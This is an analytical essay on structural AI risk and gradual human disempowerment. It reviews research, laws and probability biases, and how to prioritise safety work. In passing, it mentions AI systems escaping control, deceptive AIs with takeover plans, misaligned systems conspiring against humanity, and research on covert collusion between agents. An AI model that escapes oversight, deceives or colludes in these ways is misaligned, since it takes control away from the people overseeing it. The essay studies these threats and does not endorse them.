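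Kasirzadeh considers the objection that earlier civilisations collapsed without humanity dying out or permanently losing its potential. She replies that the modern world is much more tightly connected, and cites COVID-19 as an example of how a local crisis can spread everywhere. But COVID-19 is better evidence that shocks spread than that societies can't recover from them. World output fell by about 3% in 2020 and passed its previous level the next year. Kasirzadeh describes a terrible disaster, but she doesn't explain why survivors could never rebuild.

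The scenario also includes a good deal of misuse, since somebody launches the cyberattack and others spread disinformation. It therefore better supports the claim that structure contributes to catastrophe than the claim that structure is a distinct source of it.

Another objection is that nobody could track so many interacting problems. Kasirzadeh answers that this complexity is a reason to build better monitoring. She proposes a network of bodies that watch different sectors and share data, as financial regulators do, alongside central control of the most advanced AI. She accepts that researchers don't yet know which warning signs show that a society is near its limit. Until they do, people could mistake a dangerous decline for a series of manageable setbacks.

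### Whether people would fight back

In *Why do we need social singularity?* (August 2026), Petr Jedlička of the Czech Academy of Sciences argues that Kasirzadeh's account and that of Kulveit and colleagues both portray people as far too passive. He says both accounts assume uninterrupted technological progress and include only feedback that makes the danger worse, whereas real societies interpret what is happening to them, organise, and change course.

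In Jedlička's central mechanism, expectations change what happens. If enough depositors believe a bank will fail, they withdraw their money and it fails. A prediction about AI could instead prevent the outcome it describes, because people who expect machines to replace them may strike, vote for limits or sabotage data centres before the machines can replace anyone. Jedlička calls this a *social singularity*, a sudden change in society caused by the expectation of a technological breakthrough, whether or not the breakthrough comes.

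He gives several reasons to expect resistance. The Luddites broke textile machines in 1811 and 1812, farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s, and Hollywood writers won rules on AI after striking in 2023. The people AI threatens now are often skilled professionals, who may be better at organising. People also tend to resist when they feel someone is taking away their freedom. Finally, the United States, China and the European Union have such different institutions that they are unlikely to adopt AI in the same way or at the same speed.

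This usefully corrects any account in which everyone just watches the disaster happen, but Jedlička overstates his case against Kasirzadeh. Her diagram shows a society that partly recovers several times while becoming more fragile overall, and she mentions feedback that contains a problem until it passes some threshold. She claims that society gradually loses its ability to correct itself, not that it never had that ability.

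Kulveit and colleagues can also answer that resistance may come too late to work. They expect automated security forces to make protest much less effective, a point Jedlička mentions but doesn't refute. His own examples had mixed results: the writers gained protections while studios still needed them, but the British government suppressed the Luddites and the machines stayed. He accepts that the direct effects of machine-breaking were often short-lived.

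AI may also gain defenders. Jedlička cites a study in which children formed strong bonds with cuddly robots within days, although the robots couldn't speak. He expects that some people who love AI companions or earn their living from AI would form a political bloc against restrictions. The result could be a long conflict that doesn't necessarily correct the harms. In Kasirzadeh's scenario, riots make the collapse worse. Jedlička allows that a failed revolt could strengthen the existing order for decades.

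He estimates no probabilities and accepts that events could follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before unrest interrupted them. He also warns against survivorship bias, the mistake of judging the odds only from cases that turned out well. Societies have escaped many technological traps, but none of those traps involved machines smarter than people. His argument gives good reason to doubt any single forecast of steady decline, but it doesn't show that people would win.

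### When visible crises crowd out slow ones

Governments might notice a slow harm and still put off dealing with it. Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, describes a feedback loop that starts with AI systems designed to hold people's attention. These systems promote dramatic events, so voters demand quick action and governments move money and experts from prevention to emergencies. With fewer people who understand long-term problems, governments hand more decisions to AI. Officials then get less practice making decisions and become even less able to question the AI's advice.

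Sahoo turns part of this loop into an equation for *capacity*, meaning how well human institutions can challenge and change an AI system's recommendations:

capacity next year = capacity now × (1 − 0.08 × share of decisions delegated − 0.09 if capacity goes unused).

In Sahoo's simulations, a government that delegates everything to AI loses 17% of its remaining capacity for judgement each year, or half in under four years. The loss becomes irreversible after 15 to 20 years, though varying the rate of decline moves that point to as early as 8 years or as late as 50. Measures such as registers where people can challenge AI decisions delay irreversible loss but don't prevent it.

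Sahoo treats this consistent ending as a sign that the result is robust, but the model assumes it. Nothing in the equation lets capacity rise, whether through officials retraining or a government hiring more experts after a scandal. If delegation continues, capacity has to keep falling at any rate of decline. Sahoo also reports that his full package of reforms restores capacity, which would require something the equation leaves out.

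The evidence is weak too. Sahoo reports that US federal spending on prevention fell from $150 billion in 2007 to $92 billion in 2024, and from about 86% to 52% of total federal spending. The percentages can't be right, because the government spent about $2.7 trillion in 2007, and $150 billion is only about 6% of that. Even correct figures would be little evidence about AI, because most of those years came before governments could delegate much to it. Sahoo also cites *No temporal decay in verbal short-term memory* to support the rate at which unused skills decline, but the title suggests that the paper is evidence against decline.

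The loop is still a plausible hypothesis, and Sahoo suggests ways to look for it. Researchers could record how often officials challenge AI recommendations, or how long experts stay in prevention jobs. If officials challenge AI less often, they may have lost the skill to do so, or its advice may have improved. Giving experienced people some deliberately flawed recommendations would help distinguish the two.

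### How fast AI law has moved

Lawmakers have begun to regulate advanced AI, but mostly to prevent sudden disasters.

| Law | Timetable | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Large developers publish safety frameworks, report serious incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers |
| New York's RAISE Act | In force from January 2027 | Large developers publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 72 hours |
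| Illinois's SB 315 | Signed in July 2026, in force from January 2027, audits from 2028 | Similar duties, plus yearly independent audits |
| High-risk rules in the EU's AI Act | Postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 | Risk management, record-keeping and human oversight for AI in areas such as hiring, credit and policing |

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve an AI system helping to make a weapon of mass destruction, committing certain crimes or cyberattacks without human supervision, or escaping control, all of which are cases of misuse or misalignment. The definition wouldn't cover a $2 billion loss that built up slowly, such as AI costing a million people $2,000 each in wages.

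The state laws may still reduce competitive pressure a little. When every large developer has to publish a safety framework, a careful company is at less of a disadvantage, and auditors could make it harder for rivals to skip safety measures unnoticed. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes the Illinois audits as the first required by any state. The penalties are small, though. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) gives a maximum fine of $1 million for a first violation. The law applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so that fine would be less than 0.2% of a year's revenue.

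The European rules come closest to addressing dependence on AI. They require that people be able to understand and override a high-risk system's output, and be aware of the tendency to trust machines too much. But the rules apply to one system at a time, so a bank could replace nearly all its loan officers and still comply by keeping a few competent supervisors. No rule in the table limits how much of an institution's work AI can take over, or protects the bargaining power of the people it replaces.

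The European Union has also delayed these rules through an amendment that took effect in July 2026, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The same amendment banned apps that create fake nude images of people, and that ban began to apply in December. Sahoo would predict this quick response to a vivid harm and slower response to a diffuse one. But this is only one example, and a ban on one kind of app is much simpler to write and obey than rules for hiring, credit and policing.

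California has shown that legislators can act quickly. SB 53 was introduced in January 2025, after the governor had vetoed a stricter bill, and took effect a year later. The EU's AI Act is taking longer. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, and its first duties for high-risk systems will take effect more than six and a half years after that. That would be fast enough if people had 12 years to act, as in the slower example above, but far too late if they had 2.3 years.

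Lawmakers could tighten these rules later, as governments did with the Montreal Protocol, but they would still lack an agreed measure of human influence on which to base a limit.

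## Whether structural risk can be estimated, and which biases distort the comparison

A forecaster can predict whether any state will use a nuclear weapon before 2040, and people can later check the answer, but much structural risk can't be predicted and checked this way. In *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, Chin (2025) breaks each of six AI risks down into a hazard, an event and a consequence. The event for a biological weapon made with AI's help is its release, but a gradual loss of control has no single defining event.

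It is also unclear which outcome to estimate. Sienicki and Sienicki count a loss of human influence as existential only if it is permanent and people have no realistic way to restore it. Failure to recover by some date doesn't prove that a loss meets this standard. Fujimoto and Benz think researchers still need a formal definition of gradual disempowerment, even for military AI alone, and expect methods of detecting it to improve as the concept becomes clearer.

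Researchers also can't easily borrow numbers from related subjects. Sharma and colleagues counted disempowering chatbot conversations, but they describe gradual disempowerment as more permanent and pervasive than anything they measured. Sahoo supports an assumed 8% yearly loss of government capacity with studies of very different things. One found that organisations lose 5% to 15% of their knowledge during outsourcing, and another that people relying on AI lose 10% to 15% of a skill each month. Losing 8% a year would halve government capacity in about eight years, whereas losing 10% a month would halve a skill in under seven months.

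Almost any catastrophe can also be classed as structural. Someone can blame competition if a company rushes out a misaligned system, or weak institutions if a dictator uses AI to seize power. A forecast that most catastrophes will be structural therefore means little unless the forecaster says which ones wouldn't count as structural.

Estimates of AI risk in general have some of these problems. The essay *varieties of doom* treats doom as a range of outcomes, and its author used to give a figure of 12% while doubting that it matched any specific belief. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) argue in *Dark Speculation* that analysts can't even list the catastrophes that need probabilities. Regulators may not know how often a new drug will damage the liver, but they know what liver damage is and how to test for it. With advanced AI, nobody has thought of some of the possible harms. Extinction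 is at least easy to define, whereas two people could study the same country in 2050 and disagree about whether its citizens had lost their influence.

### Dividing the risk into parts

One way to estimate the total risk is to split it into smaller judgements. *We made a map of the doom debate* (Herrington, 2026) describes a website for doing this, built by a team at the research programme AI Safety Camp. Users first estimate the chance that AI makes an existential catastrophe more likely. They then divide the worlds where it does by whether one AI system contributes more to the danger than all others combined, and estimate the chance of catastrophe in each group. The website calculates the total.

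It also shows how sensitive the total is to each input (the derivative). In one example, raising the chance of catastrophe in worlds with many dangerous systems from 10% to 15% adds 2.2 percentage points to a user's total. That user must give such worlds a probability of about 2.2 ÷ 5, or 44%. A second user, who lowers the same input from 15% to 10%, loses 2.4 points, which implies a probability of about 48%. The two users can therefore see how much of the difference between their totals comes from this one disagreement.

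But high sensitivity doesn't mean high risk. Two people who give those worlds a 44% probability get the same sensitivity, even if one thinks the worlds are perfectly safe and the other thinks they are deadly. The attributable share would be zero for the first person and large for the second.

The split also doesn't separate structural risk from other risks. Herrington's example of a single dangerous system is a missile detector that a nuclear power has trusted with retaliation, which is very close to Critch's flash war, and that has a structural cause. Several misaligned systems that conspire against humanity count as a risk from many systems, even though the main cause is misalignment. A user's answers therefore can't show how much of the risk the user considers structural.

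Readers of the post thought the tree left out more important questions, such as how fast AI will improve, whether current alignment techniques will keep working, and whether governments will agree to a ban. The website includes sample answers for well-known figures, but an AI system guessed these from public statements, and the figures haven't endorsed them. The exercise helped its makers notice that they had been assuming a dangerous AI would want to cause harm. They came to think that a catastrophic mistake by an otherwise aligned system was much more likely than they had believed.

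In *are we locked into p doom* (2026), another member of the project objects to the whole approach, arguing that many branches of such trees depend on undefined words like "goal" and "dangerous", so the probabilities are "intuitions cosplaying in mathematical structure". The essay proposes estimating a condition instead of an event, namely whether humanity is "locked in", which means that AI makes dangerous conditions worse faster than people can correct them.

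This definition suits slow harms better, because nobody has to give the disaster an exact date. But the result depends on which measures count when deciding what people "can" correct. In the early 1980s the ozone layer was deteriorating and no treaty limited the chemicals responsible. If only existing measures count, the world would count as locked in a few years before governments solved the problem. If future treaties count too, somebody has to predict them, which is the judgement the new definition was supposed to avoid.

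Sienicki and Sienicki divide the risk differently, by whether an existential outcome comes with a civilisation-scale catastrophe:

total existential risk = chance of catastrophe × chance that it proves existential + chance of an existential outcome without one.

Suppose a catastrophe has a 10% chance of happening, one catastrophe in ten would be existential, and people have a 3% chance of permanently losing their influence without any catastrophe. The total existential risk is 1% + 3%, or 4%, and an analyst who considered only catastrophes would miss three quarters of it. These numbers are invented. Sienicki and Sienicki give none and don't rank the causes.

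The formula gives gradual disempowerment a separate term, but it doesn't isolate structural risk either, since a war that nobody wanted belongs in the first term. Its main benefit is that researchers can look for different evidence on each part, such as how often people detect dangerous behaviour in time, or how often intervention then works. Researchers can learn much less from such studies about whether a loss would be permanent. Recovery from a local power failure, for example, is weak evidence about recovery from a worldwide collapse.

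Sienicki and Sienicki also warn against judging safety only by the chance of recovery after a catastrophe. Suppose 20 of 100 possible futures contain a catastrophe, and two of those catastrophes are existential. A safeguard prevents 14 of the recoverable catastrophes and one of the existential ones. The share of catastrophes that people recover from falls from 90% to 80%, even though existential risk has halved.

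### Why a detailed story seems likely

Any formula needs people to supply the probabilities, and psychologists have found that detail can distort their estimates. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, described a woman called Linda who had studied philosophy and cared deeply about social justice. They asked 142 students whether she was more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who was active in the feminist movement. 85% chose the second answer, which can't be more likely because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. This mistake is called the *conjunction fallacy*.

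Physicians made the same mistake in an average of 91% of tests about patients' symptoms, so their medical knowledge didn't prevent it. Training in statistics helped more. When people rated each statement about Linda separately, 82% of untrained students made the error, compared with 36% of graduate students who had taken several statistics courses.

Tversky and Kahneman also tested 115 people at a forecasting conference in 1982, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations the next year, and gave an average of 0.14%. Another group estimated the chance of both a suspension and a Soviet invasion of Poland, and gave an average of 0.47%, more than three times as high. The invasion made the story easier to believe because it supplied a cause for the suspension.

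The effect varies in strength. *On the conjunction fallacy in probability judgment* (Charness, Karni and Levin, 2009) repeated the Linda experiment with small payments for correct answers and found significantly fewer errors, especially when people could discuss the question first. In one of Tversky and Kahneman's experiments, though, students betting on dice made a similar mistake about as often with real money (65%) as without it (62%).

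Both sides of the AI debate tell stories that this fallacy could make seem more likely than they are. Accounts of AI takeover often include a deceptive system with a plan. The Production Web is also a detailed chain of causes, and so is Kasirzadeh's 2040 scenario, which gives exact figures for jobs and wealth. Each added detail makes a story less likely to come true exactly as told, even if it makes the story more convincing.

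People also overestimate how common or likely something is when examples come to mind easily, a bias psychologists call *availability*. Tversky and Kahneman asked one group how many seven-letter words ending in "-ing" they would expect in four pages of a novel, and another group how many seven-letter words with "n" as the sixth letter. The median guesses were 13.4 and 4.7, although every seven-letter word ending in "-ing" has "n" as its sixth letter. A robot army is easier to picture than a slow loss of bargaining power, so this bias probably makes some structural risks seem smaller than they are, though not nuclear war, which is very easy to picture.

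Carpenter and colleagues suggest that one team write detailed scenarios of AI catastrophes and that independent underwriters estimate how likely and how costly each would be. They take the idea from American terrorism insurance, where the government has asked insurers to estimate their losses from a hypothetical car bomb spreading radioactive caesium at a named street corner in Atlanta.

Independence should help, because someone who has spent weeks on a story may be too attached to it. But a story can also mislead people who didn't write it, as the one about Poland misled the analysts in 1982. Underwriters could guard against this by estimating the probability of an outcome before they read how it might happen. They would also have less reason than usual to estimate the risk of extinction accurately, since no insurer would be left to pay a claim.

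### Many small routes

A story with five steps, each 70% likely given the earlier ones, has a 17% chance of coming true (0.7⁵). Ten independent routes to disaster, each with a 2% chance, have an 18% chance of producing at least one disaster (1 − 0.98¹⁰). The probabilities are nearly equal, but the story probably seems much likelier because each of its steps is likely, while each route is unlikely. Tversky and Kahneman warned that using scenarios to judge probability favours outcomes reached through a chain of likely steps. If structural risk consists of many unlikely routes, people may underrate it for this reason.

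The total for the ten routes is fragile, though.

| Assumption about the ten routes | Chance of at least one disaster |
|---|---|
| Independent, 2% each | 18% |
| All need one condition with a 10% chance, then have a 20% chance each | 9% |
| All happen together or not at all, 2% | 2% |
| Independent, 0.2% each | 2% |

Many structural routes share a condition, such as competition strong enough to defeat regulation, so 18% is probably too high. The last row may matter even more. Few people can reliably tell a 2% chance from a 0.2% chance, and in the 1982 experiment one extra detail more than tripled the estimate. If the estimate for each route were inflated that much, the total would be inflated by almost as much.

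Vagueness can also hide a weak step, such as the assumption of uninterrupted AI progress that Jedlička finds in gradual scenarios. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, he cites a related model of self-improving AI with an explicit assumption of "no external disruptions". If people had a 5% chance each year of successfully changing course, the chance of 30 years without interruption would be 21% (0.95³⁰). A story that says only that influence "gradually erodes" doesn't prompt readers to consider that probability.

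But multiplying steps can also introduce a bias. In an online exchange with the forum writer violet hour, a critic complained that Carlsmith assumes humanity is fine by default and then lists what has to go wrong. One could instead list what has to go right. If survival needs five things to go right, each with a 70% chance, the chance of survival is 17% and that of catastrophe is 83%. Neither list is wrong in itself, so an analyst needs a reason for treating safety or disaster as the default.

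The way people divide up a problem affects their estimates too. Engineers use *fault trees*, diagrams that sort the ways a system could fail into branches. A 1978 study, *Fault trees*, found that people barely noticed when a tree left out possible causes, and that they judged a cause more important when the tree split it into two branches. *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees* (Russo and Kolzow, 1994) found that people shown a tree with branches removed moved too little of those branches' probability to "all other" causes, partly because they didn't think of the missing ones.

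The AI Safety Camp website divides the danger from a single AI into three outcomes but leaves the danger from many systems whole. The 2020 survey of specialists had a similar imbalance, since three of its five scenarios involved AI systems with the wrong goals. Both designs may have raised estimates for misaligned AI by listing it in more parts. Listing losses of influence over the economy, culture and the state separately could raise estimates of structural risk in the same way.

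### Kulveit's shell games and flinches

Kulveit thinks experts underrate gradual disempowerment partly because of a "shell game" in which people keep moving the problem to another field. If he says AI will weaken workers, they answer that the state will redistribute income. If he says the state will need its citizens less, they answer that culture and democracy will restrain it. If he says AI will change the culture, they look for a solution in economics or government. He thinks specialists do this especially often, because they understand one system well and rely on the others to keep working.

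Suppose the economy, culture and the state each have a 20% chance of failing to protect people's influence. If the failures are independent and one working system is enough to protect that influence, people lose it only when all three fail, which has a 0.8% chance. If all three fail for the same reason, because none of them needs people any more, the chance is 20%. If the failures start independently but any one of them brings down the other systems, the chance is about 49% (1 − 0.8³). Experts could therefore give a reasonable estimate for each system and still leave the total risk anywhere between 0.8% and 49%.

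The shell game is therefore a real argument about shared causes, and critics can answer it. Davidson did so when he explained why owners would keep their wealth and how that wealth could protect their influence elsewhere. Researchers could also test whether experts shift the problem to other fields by asking economists, political scientists and scholars of culture to judge all three fields. Kulveit would be right if each group expected its own field to fail and the others to cope. If each group thought its own field would hold, its confidence would be much better evidence against him.

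Kulveit's other complaint is harder to test. He says that intelligent people often "flinch": they follow the argument at first, then turn to a more familiar danger or treat the argument as a story they already know. But someone who calls it a version of Christiano's argument may be avoiding it, or may have found a real similarity. If every such reply counts as a flinch, any disagreement will seem to confirm Kulveit's account. He presents the account as subjective, says he doesn't mean it as criticism, and admits he doesn't know what is going on.

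Kulveit's readers offered simpler explanations. One said most people hear a short summary, think it's wrong, and don't trust the author enough to read further. Another said researchers see far more theories than they can evaluate. This reader had spent 20 to 30 minutes on the paper and hadn't found it easy. Kulveit replied that he was describing people who did discuss the argument, not people who ignored it. His reply answers the point about lack of time, but those who joined the discussion may still have judged the argument weak.

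A third reader wanted a much more detailed account of how the state or democracy might change over five years. More detail would make weak steps easier to find. But unless people estimated the probability of each step, the detail could also persuade them for the wrong reason, as it did in the example of the invasion of Poland.

### The pull of researchers' own work

Researchers also have practical reasons to work on some dangers rather than others. One of Kulveit's readers, who works on technical alignment, admitted having many ideas for that work and none for gradual disempowerment, and feeling tempted to dismiss gradual disempowerment to carry on with alignment. This reader still thought the alignment work was worth continuing because it was going well. That can be a good reason to choose a project, but it doesn't make gradual disempowerment less likely.

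Kulveit thinks careers, funding and professional networks in AI safety strengthen this preference. He guesses that fewer than ten economists take his argument seriously, and says funders are hard to persuade because the argument spans so many disciplines. He also thinks researchers at AI companies have little incentive to examine whether their companies' plans would end badly even if the technology worked as intended.

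The same suspicion applies to people who emphasise structural risk. Kulveit's research is about gradual disempowerment, and Critch published his 50% estimate for industrial dehumanization in an essay explaining why he works on AI in healthcare. We can't tell from people's jobs whether they chose the work because they feared a danger or came to fear the danger more after years of working on it.

A researcher's background can also affect which parts of a problem they examine closely. According to *are we locked into p doom*, an early tree by the AI Safety Camp team had about a dozen branches for what an AI system could do and only two for the world around it. The participant who worked on those two branches developed a theory in which the state of the world mattered most and AI was one influence among many.

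## What to work on if structural causes dominate

Even if competition and interacting systems cause most of the risk from AI, they may not be what most people should work on, because a large danger may be very hard to reduce or may already have plenty of people working on it. In *A 15-year search for the world's most pressing problem*, Benjamin Todd, who co-founded the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, advises people to look for problems that are solvable and neglected as well as big, because an extra person can do the most good on such problems.

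According to 80,000 Hours' *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)*, work such as treating diarrhoea may have saved more lives than world peace would have. Yearly deaths from diarrhoea have fallen by about 3 million over five decades, partly thanks to a very cheap treatment. Wars and political famines killed about 2 million people a year on average in the twentieth century.

The same reasoning applies to AI. Suppose the total risk of catastrophe is 20 percentage points, with 12 from structural causes, 6 from misalignment and 2 from everything else. Suppose also that one unit of work, perhaps a year of a good researcher's time, removes either 0.1% of the structural risk or 0.5% of the misalignment risk. Work on structural causes then reduces the total risk by 12 × 0.1% = 0.012 points, and work on misalignment reduces it by 6 × 0.5% = 0.03 points. Misalignment is the better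 choice, even though it's only half as large a risk. These numbers are invented, and the ranking reverses under several other assumptions.

| Change to the example | Points saved by structural work | Points saved by misalignment work |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.012 | 0.030 |
| Structural work removes 0.3% of structural risk | 0.036 | 0.030 |
| Misalignment work removes only 0.15% of misalignment risk | 0.012 | 0.009 |
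| Structural risk is 16 points and misalignment 2 | 0.016 | 0.010 |
| Structural work also removes 0.4% of misalignment risk | 0.036 | 0.030 |
| Misalignment work also raises structural risk by 0.2% | 0.012 | 0.006 |

The last row could be right if companies hand over more decisions once AI systems become more obedient. The row above it applies to work that slows a race, because careful developers might then catch a misaligned system in time.

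The choice between structural and misalignment work depends less on the size of each risk than on how much a year of work achieves. Structural risk would have to be five times as large as misalignment risk (15 points against 3) for the two kinds of work to be equally useful, but an estimate of what a year of work achieves could easily be wrong by a factor of ten.

The value of an extra person also depends on how many people already work on a problem. 80,000 Hours estimates that about 1,000 people work on AI alignment and control, and only tens on many other risks. Suppose 50 people work on structural risk, and doubling their number would remove only 2% of it, or 0.24 points. Each extra person would then remove 0.0048 points. If doubling the 1,000 alignment researchers would remove 20% of misalignment risk, or 1.2 points, each extra person would remove 0.0012 points, a quarter as much. But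 the figure of 50 is debatable, because diplomats, competition regulators and arms control experts already work on parts of structural risk. If 1,000 of them count, each extra person would remove only 0.00024 points.

Critch's own estimates give a different reason to choose structural work. He assigns 35 percentage points of risk to early loss of control and 50 to industrial dehumanization. If worlds rescued from early loss of control still face the 77% risk that his figures imply, removing 0.5% of the first risk lowers total risk by only 0.04 points, while removing 0.1% of the second lowers it by 0.05. Critch can therefore reasonably choose structural work even if it removes only a fifth as large a share of the risk it targets, though he still spends a day or more each week on the control problem.

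### Critch's bets on bargaining and healthcare

Critch decided around 2016 that people would neglect the risks from many interacting AI systems, because those risks are harder to turn into concrete research problems. He first worked on *open-source game theory*, which studies agents that can read each other's code. If two automated companies were each willing to slow down provided the other did, each could inspect the other's software before committing. This would help with the step in the Production Web where everyone fails to agree on when to slow down. It wouldn't help with a company that doesn't want to slow down, or one that hides a second system.

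He has since moved into business. He wants people to keep building up the industries of the human economy, such as healthcare. Companies in those industries have a commercial reason to lobby for policies that keep people alive. He hopes they can keep pace with the machine economy if they also gain enough from AI over the next few years. He describes the aim as regulatory capture by humanity, with people acting as a special interest group against machines.

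His own company uses AI to gather a patient's medical records, research a health question and prepare the patient for a doctor's appointment. He also volunteers for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which gives grants to businesses without taking shares in them.

One reader asked how people could keep this regulatory capture going with no economic, political or military power to enforce it. Critch answered that they couldn't, and that people must, almost by definition, keep some economic or political power to avoid extinction. He sees healthcare as a place where they still have some because they are the final customers.

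This clarifies the plan but doesn't resolve the main difficulty. Patients have influence as customers only while they, their insurers or their governments can pay. Another reader objected that industries serving machines can grow so much faster that anything specific to humans soon becomes a tiny share of the economy. Healthcare is now about 18% of the American economy. If it grew 30% a year while everything else grew 50%, its share would fall to about 2.5% within 15 years.

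A small industry can keep a lot of political power. Farming makes up less than 2% of the European Union's economy, yet farm subsidies take about a third of the EU's budget. But European farmers can vote and block roads with tractors, and governments have to care about both. Critch's bet therefore looks more useful for strengthening people's position while they still have political power than for preserving that position once their power is gone. It's also unclear how much one more healthcare company adds, since ordinary investors already put a lot of money into medical AI.

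### Tracking and protecting human influence

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit and his co-authors propose four kinds of work. Researchers would measure how much influence people and AI systems have, so that governments notice early if human influence declines. Laws, taxes and social norms would limit AI's influence while people still have a say. Better democratic processes and AI delegates would strengthen human influence. Researchers would also study how to align whole systems of institutions, people and AI, because fixing one institution may only move the problem to another.

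Measurement is the easiest place to start. Fujimoto and Benz summarise the main research questions, which include how to distinguish AI that helps people from AI that displaces their influence, and where the tipping points are. Duvenaud has described a planned index of how much agency people are losing. He also mentions language models trained only on text up to a date such as 1950, which researchers could use to test forecasting methods against later events. In 2025, one of the paper's co-authors published a list of projects and expected that a motivated undergraduate could make useful progress on many of them in 10 to 20 hours, which suggests that much of the easy work had not been done.

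An index reduces risk only if somebody acts on it. The paper treats limits on AI's influence as stopgaps. One possible limit is a tax on tokens, the fragments of text that AI models process. *Position* (2026) argues that governments should pass a token tax before AI replaces most workers, while they still have a reason to help their citizens.

But a token tax would also make the government depend on AI for its income, much as some states depend on oil. Paying the money directly to citizens might help. Alaska has done this with some of its oil wealth since 1982, but its governor cut the payment in half in 2016, so direct payments still depend on political support.

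### Cooperative AI and agreements between states

*Cooperative AI* is research on how to help AI systems with different owners reach good outcomes together, and how to detect when they collude or attack each other. In June 2026, Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* announced up to $10 million for such research worldwide, in partnership with Schmidt Sciences, the Cooperative AI Foundation, Google's charitable arm and the British research agency ARIA.

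The Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Fund for Multi-Agent Safety* offers grants of up to $1 million for one to two years, so it could pay for ten of the largest projects. Applicants were due to hear the results in autumn 2026. The funders expect companies to solve some multi-agent safety problems for commercial reasons and want to pay for work on the rest. An ARIA programme that helped inspire the fund aims to let agents make secure contracts without an intermediary. Such contracts could reduce conflict between AI-run companies, but companies could also use them to enforce a cartel.

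Interest in the field seems to exceed the money available. Cooperative AI Foundation's *Announcing the 2026 Cooperative AI PhD Fellows* reports 240 applications, 35% more than the year before, for 14 places. One fellow is studying how agents coordinate covertly, and another is building decoy agents to test whether others will collude with them. The foundation's *Cooperative AI PhD Fellowship 2027* offers each fellow $7,000 a year for computing and conferences but no tuition or living stipend.

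Agreements between states would address the race directly. *How to make the future better* suggests treaties that include the United States and China, or a credible American promise to share the benefits of AGI and respect other countries' sovereignty. Other countries would then feel less need to build AGI themselves. Such a promise resembles the prize-sharing in Tan's model, which can remove the incentive to go first, but it is much weaker because the winner of the race could break it. No such treaty exists. The planned hotline between the White House and China for reporting AI incidents would help in a crisis, but it wouldn't stop anyone from racing.

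### Whether to leave the work for later

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Davidson recommends putting off much of this work because he expects a slow loss of influence to leave more time to respond than a takeover or coup would. Even someone who thinks structural risk is larger therefore has a good reason to work on alignment first.

The strength of his advice depends on whether people will still be able to act later. If a year of work later would achieve five times as much as a year now, waiting is better as long as the chance of still having influence is above 20%. The case for waiting is weak for measurement, because nobody can later collect data from before AI spread. People may need to act on taxes and constitutional protections while politicians still depend on the public. Researchers quoted in CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of* (October 2026) think the time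 to prepare is now.

Davidson also thinks many of the paper's suggested measures aim to stop AI from replacing humans, which he considers a mistake once there is strong evidence that AI is deeply aligned. In his view, a rule that keeps a person in charge of a decision could then make the decision worse without making anyone safer.

Greenblatt puts misalignment first too, but *The best approaches for mitigating “the intelligence curse” (or gradual disempowerment)* offers three measures for people who worry about losing influence gradually. The "intelligence curse" is the idea that governments and companies will neglect people whose labour they don't need. The first measure he lists is a rule that AI companies must let outsiders retrain and adapt their models, so that many firms could compete to sell versions that are loyal to the user. He also wants individuals to have AI representatives,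 and the public to know more about what AI can do so that people negotiate while they still have power.

Greenblatt's first measure would let the public use adapted versions of powerful models. Companies would not have to release the models outright, which he thinks would be dangerous. One critic replied that AI companies would still collect the profits and keep more advanced models for themselves. Greenblatt partly addresses the concern about withheld models, since he also wants companies to make new models available more often. Another critic thought AI representatives would arrive too late, because an AI good enough to protect an unskilled worker from a corporation's lawyers would also be good enough to replace that worker.

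Greenblatt gives low priority to making people who use AI tools more productive, because businesses already have huge incentives to do that. He favors redistributing wealth but doubts that an extra person can do much about it now. He spent about an hour and a half on the list, so it's better treated as a set of ideas than as a considered ranking.

80,000 Hours also hasn't reached a firm view. Its profile of the problem, likewise called *Gradual Disempowerment*, says the best interventions are unclear and mainly recommends more research. It lists several reasons for doubt, including that there may be no good solutions and that advanced AI may solve the problem by default. 80,000 Hours places gradual disempowerment among its "emerging priorities", and power-seeking AI and extreme power concentration among its "core problems". But it also counts war between great powers as a core problem, so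 it doesn't rank structural risks low in general.

Uncertainty about solutions can be a reason to do some exploratory work. If a programme has a 10% chance of removing 3% of structural risk per unit of work and otherwise does nothing, it removes 0.3% on average, which is enough to make it a better use of effort than misalignment work in the earlier example. With fairly little effort, a few people could find out whether the programme works while everyone else waits for the answer.

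Little money has been spent on such questions. *Forethought a new AI macrostrategy group* describes a research organisation co-founded by Davidson that had enough money from two donors to last until about March 2026 and was seeking $1 million to $2 million more.

### Shared measures and conflicts

Some measures make sense whether misalignment or structural causes are the larger danger. Critch thinks the most promising way to prevent an early loss of control is a strict ban on fully automated AI research, combined with flexible rules for other uses. Such a ban would also slow the race if rival countries adopted it. Tools for checking what a data centre is doing would help regulators enforce the ban and help states trust a treaty. If work on such tools removed 0.2% of each risk in the example, it would lower the total by 18 × 0.2% = 0.036 points, more than the 0.03 from misalignment work alone.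 Independent audits and honest AI advisers could also help with both risks.

Other measures conflict with each other. In *New 80k problem profile*, Rose Hadshar observes that people working on extreme power concentration often choose measures that help with only one route to it, such as deliberate power grabs or gradual disempowerment. Letting everyone adapt powerful models, for example, spreads power but makes misuse easier, so Greenblatt would add controls against biological weapons. Whoever runs those controls gains some power over everyone else's AI.

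The sharpest conflict is over merging AI projects. A single Western project wouldn't have to race against other Western companies, but whoever controlled it would have few rivals to restrain them. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* calls the overall effect of merging very unclear, but leans tentatively against it because it would concentrate power. Even the effect on racing is uncertain, because China might speed up in response. One project might be easier to protect from theft, but Forethought notes it could also provoke larger and earlier attacks.

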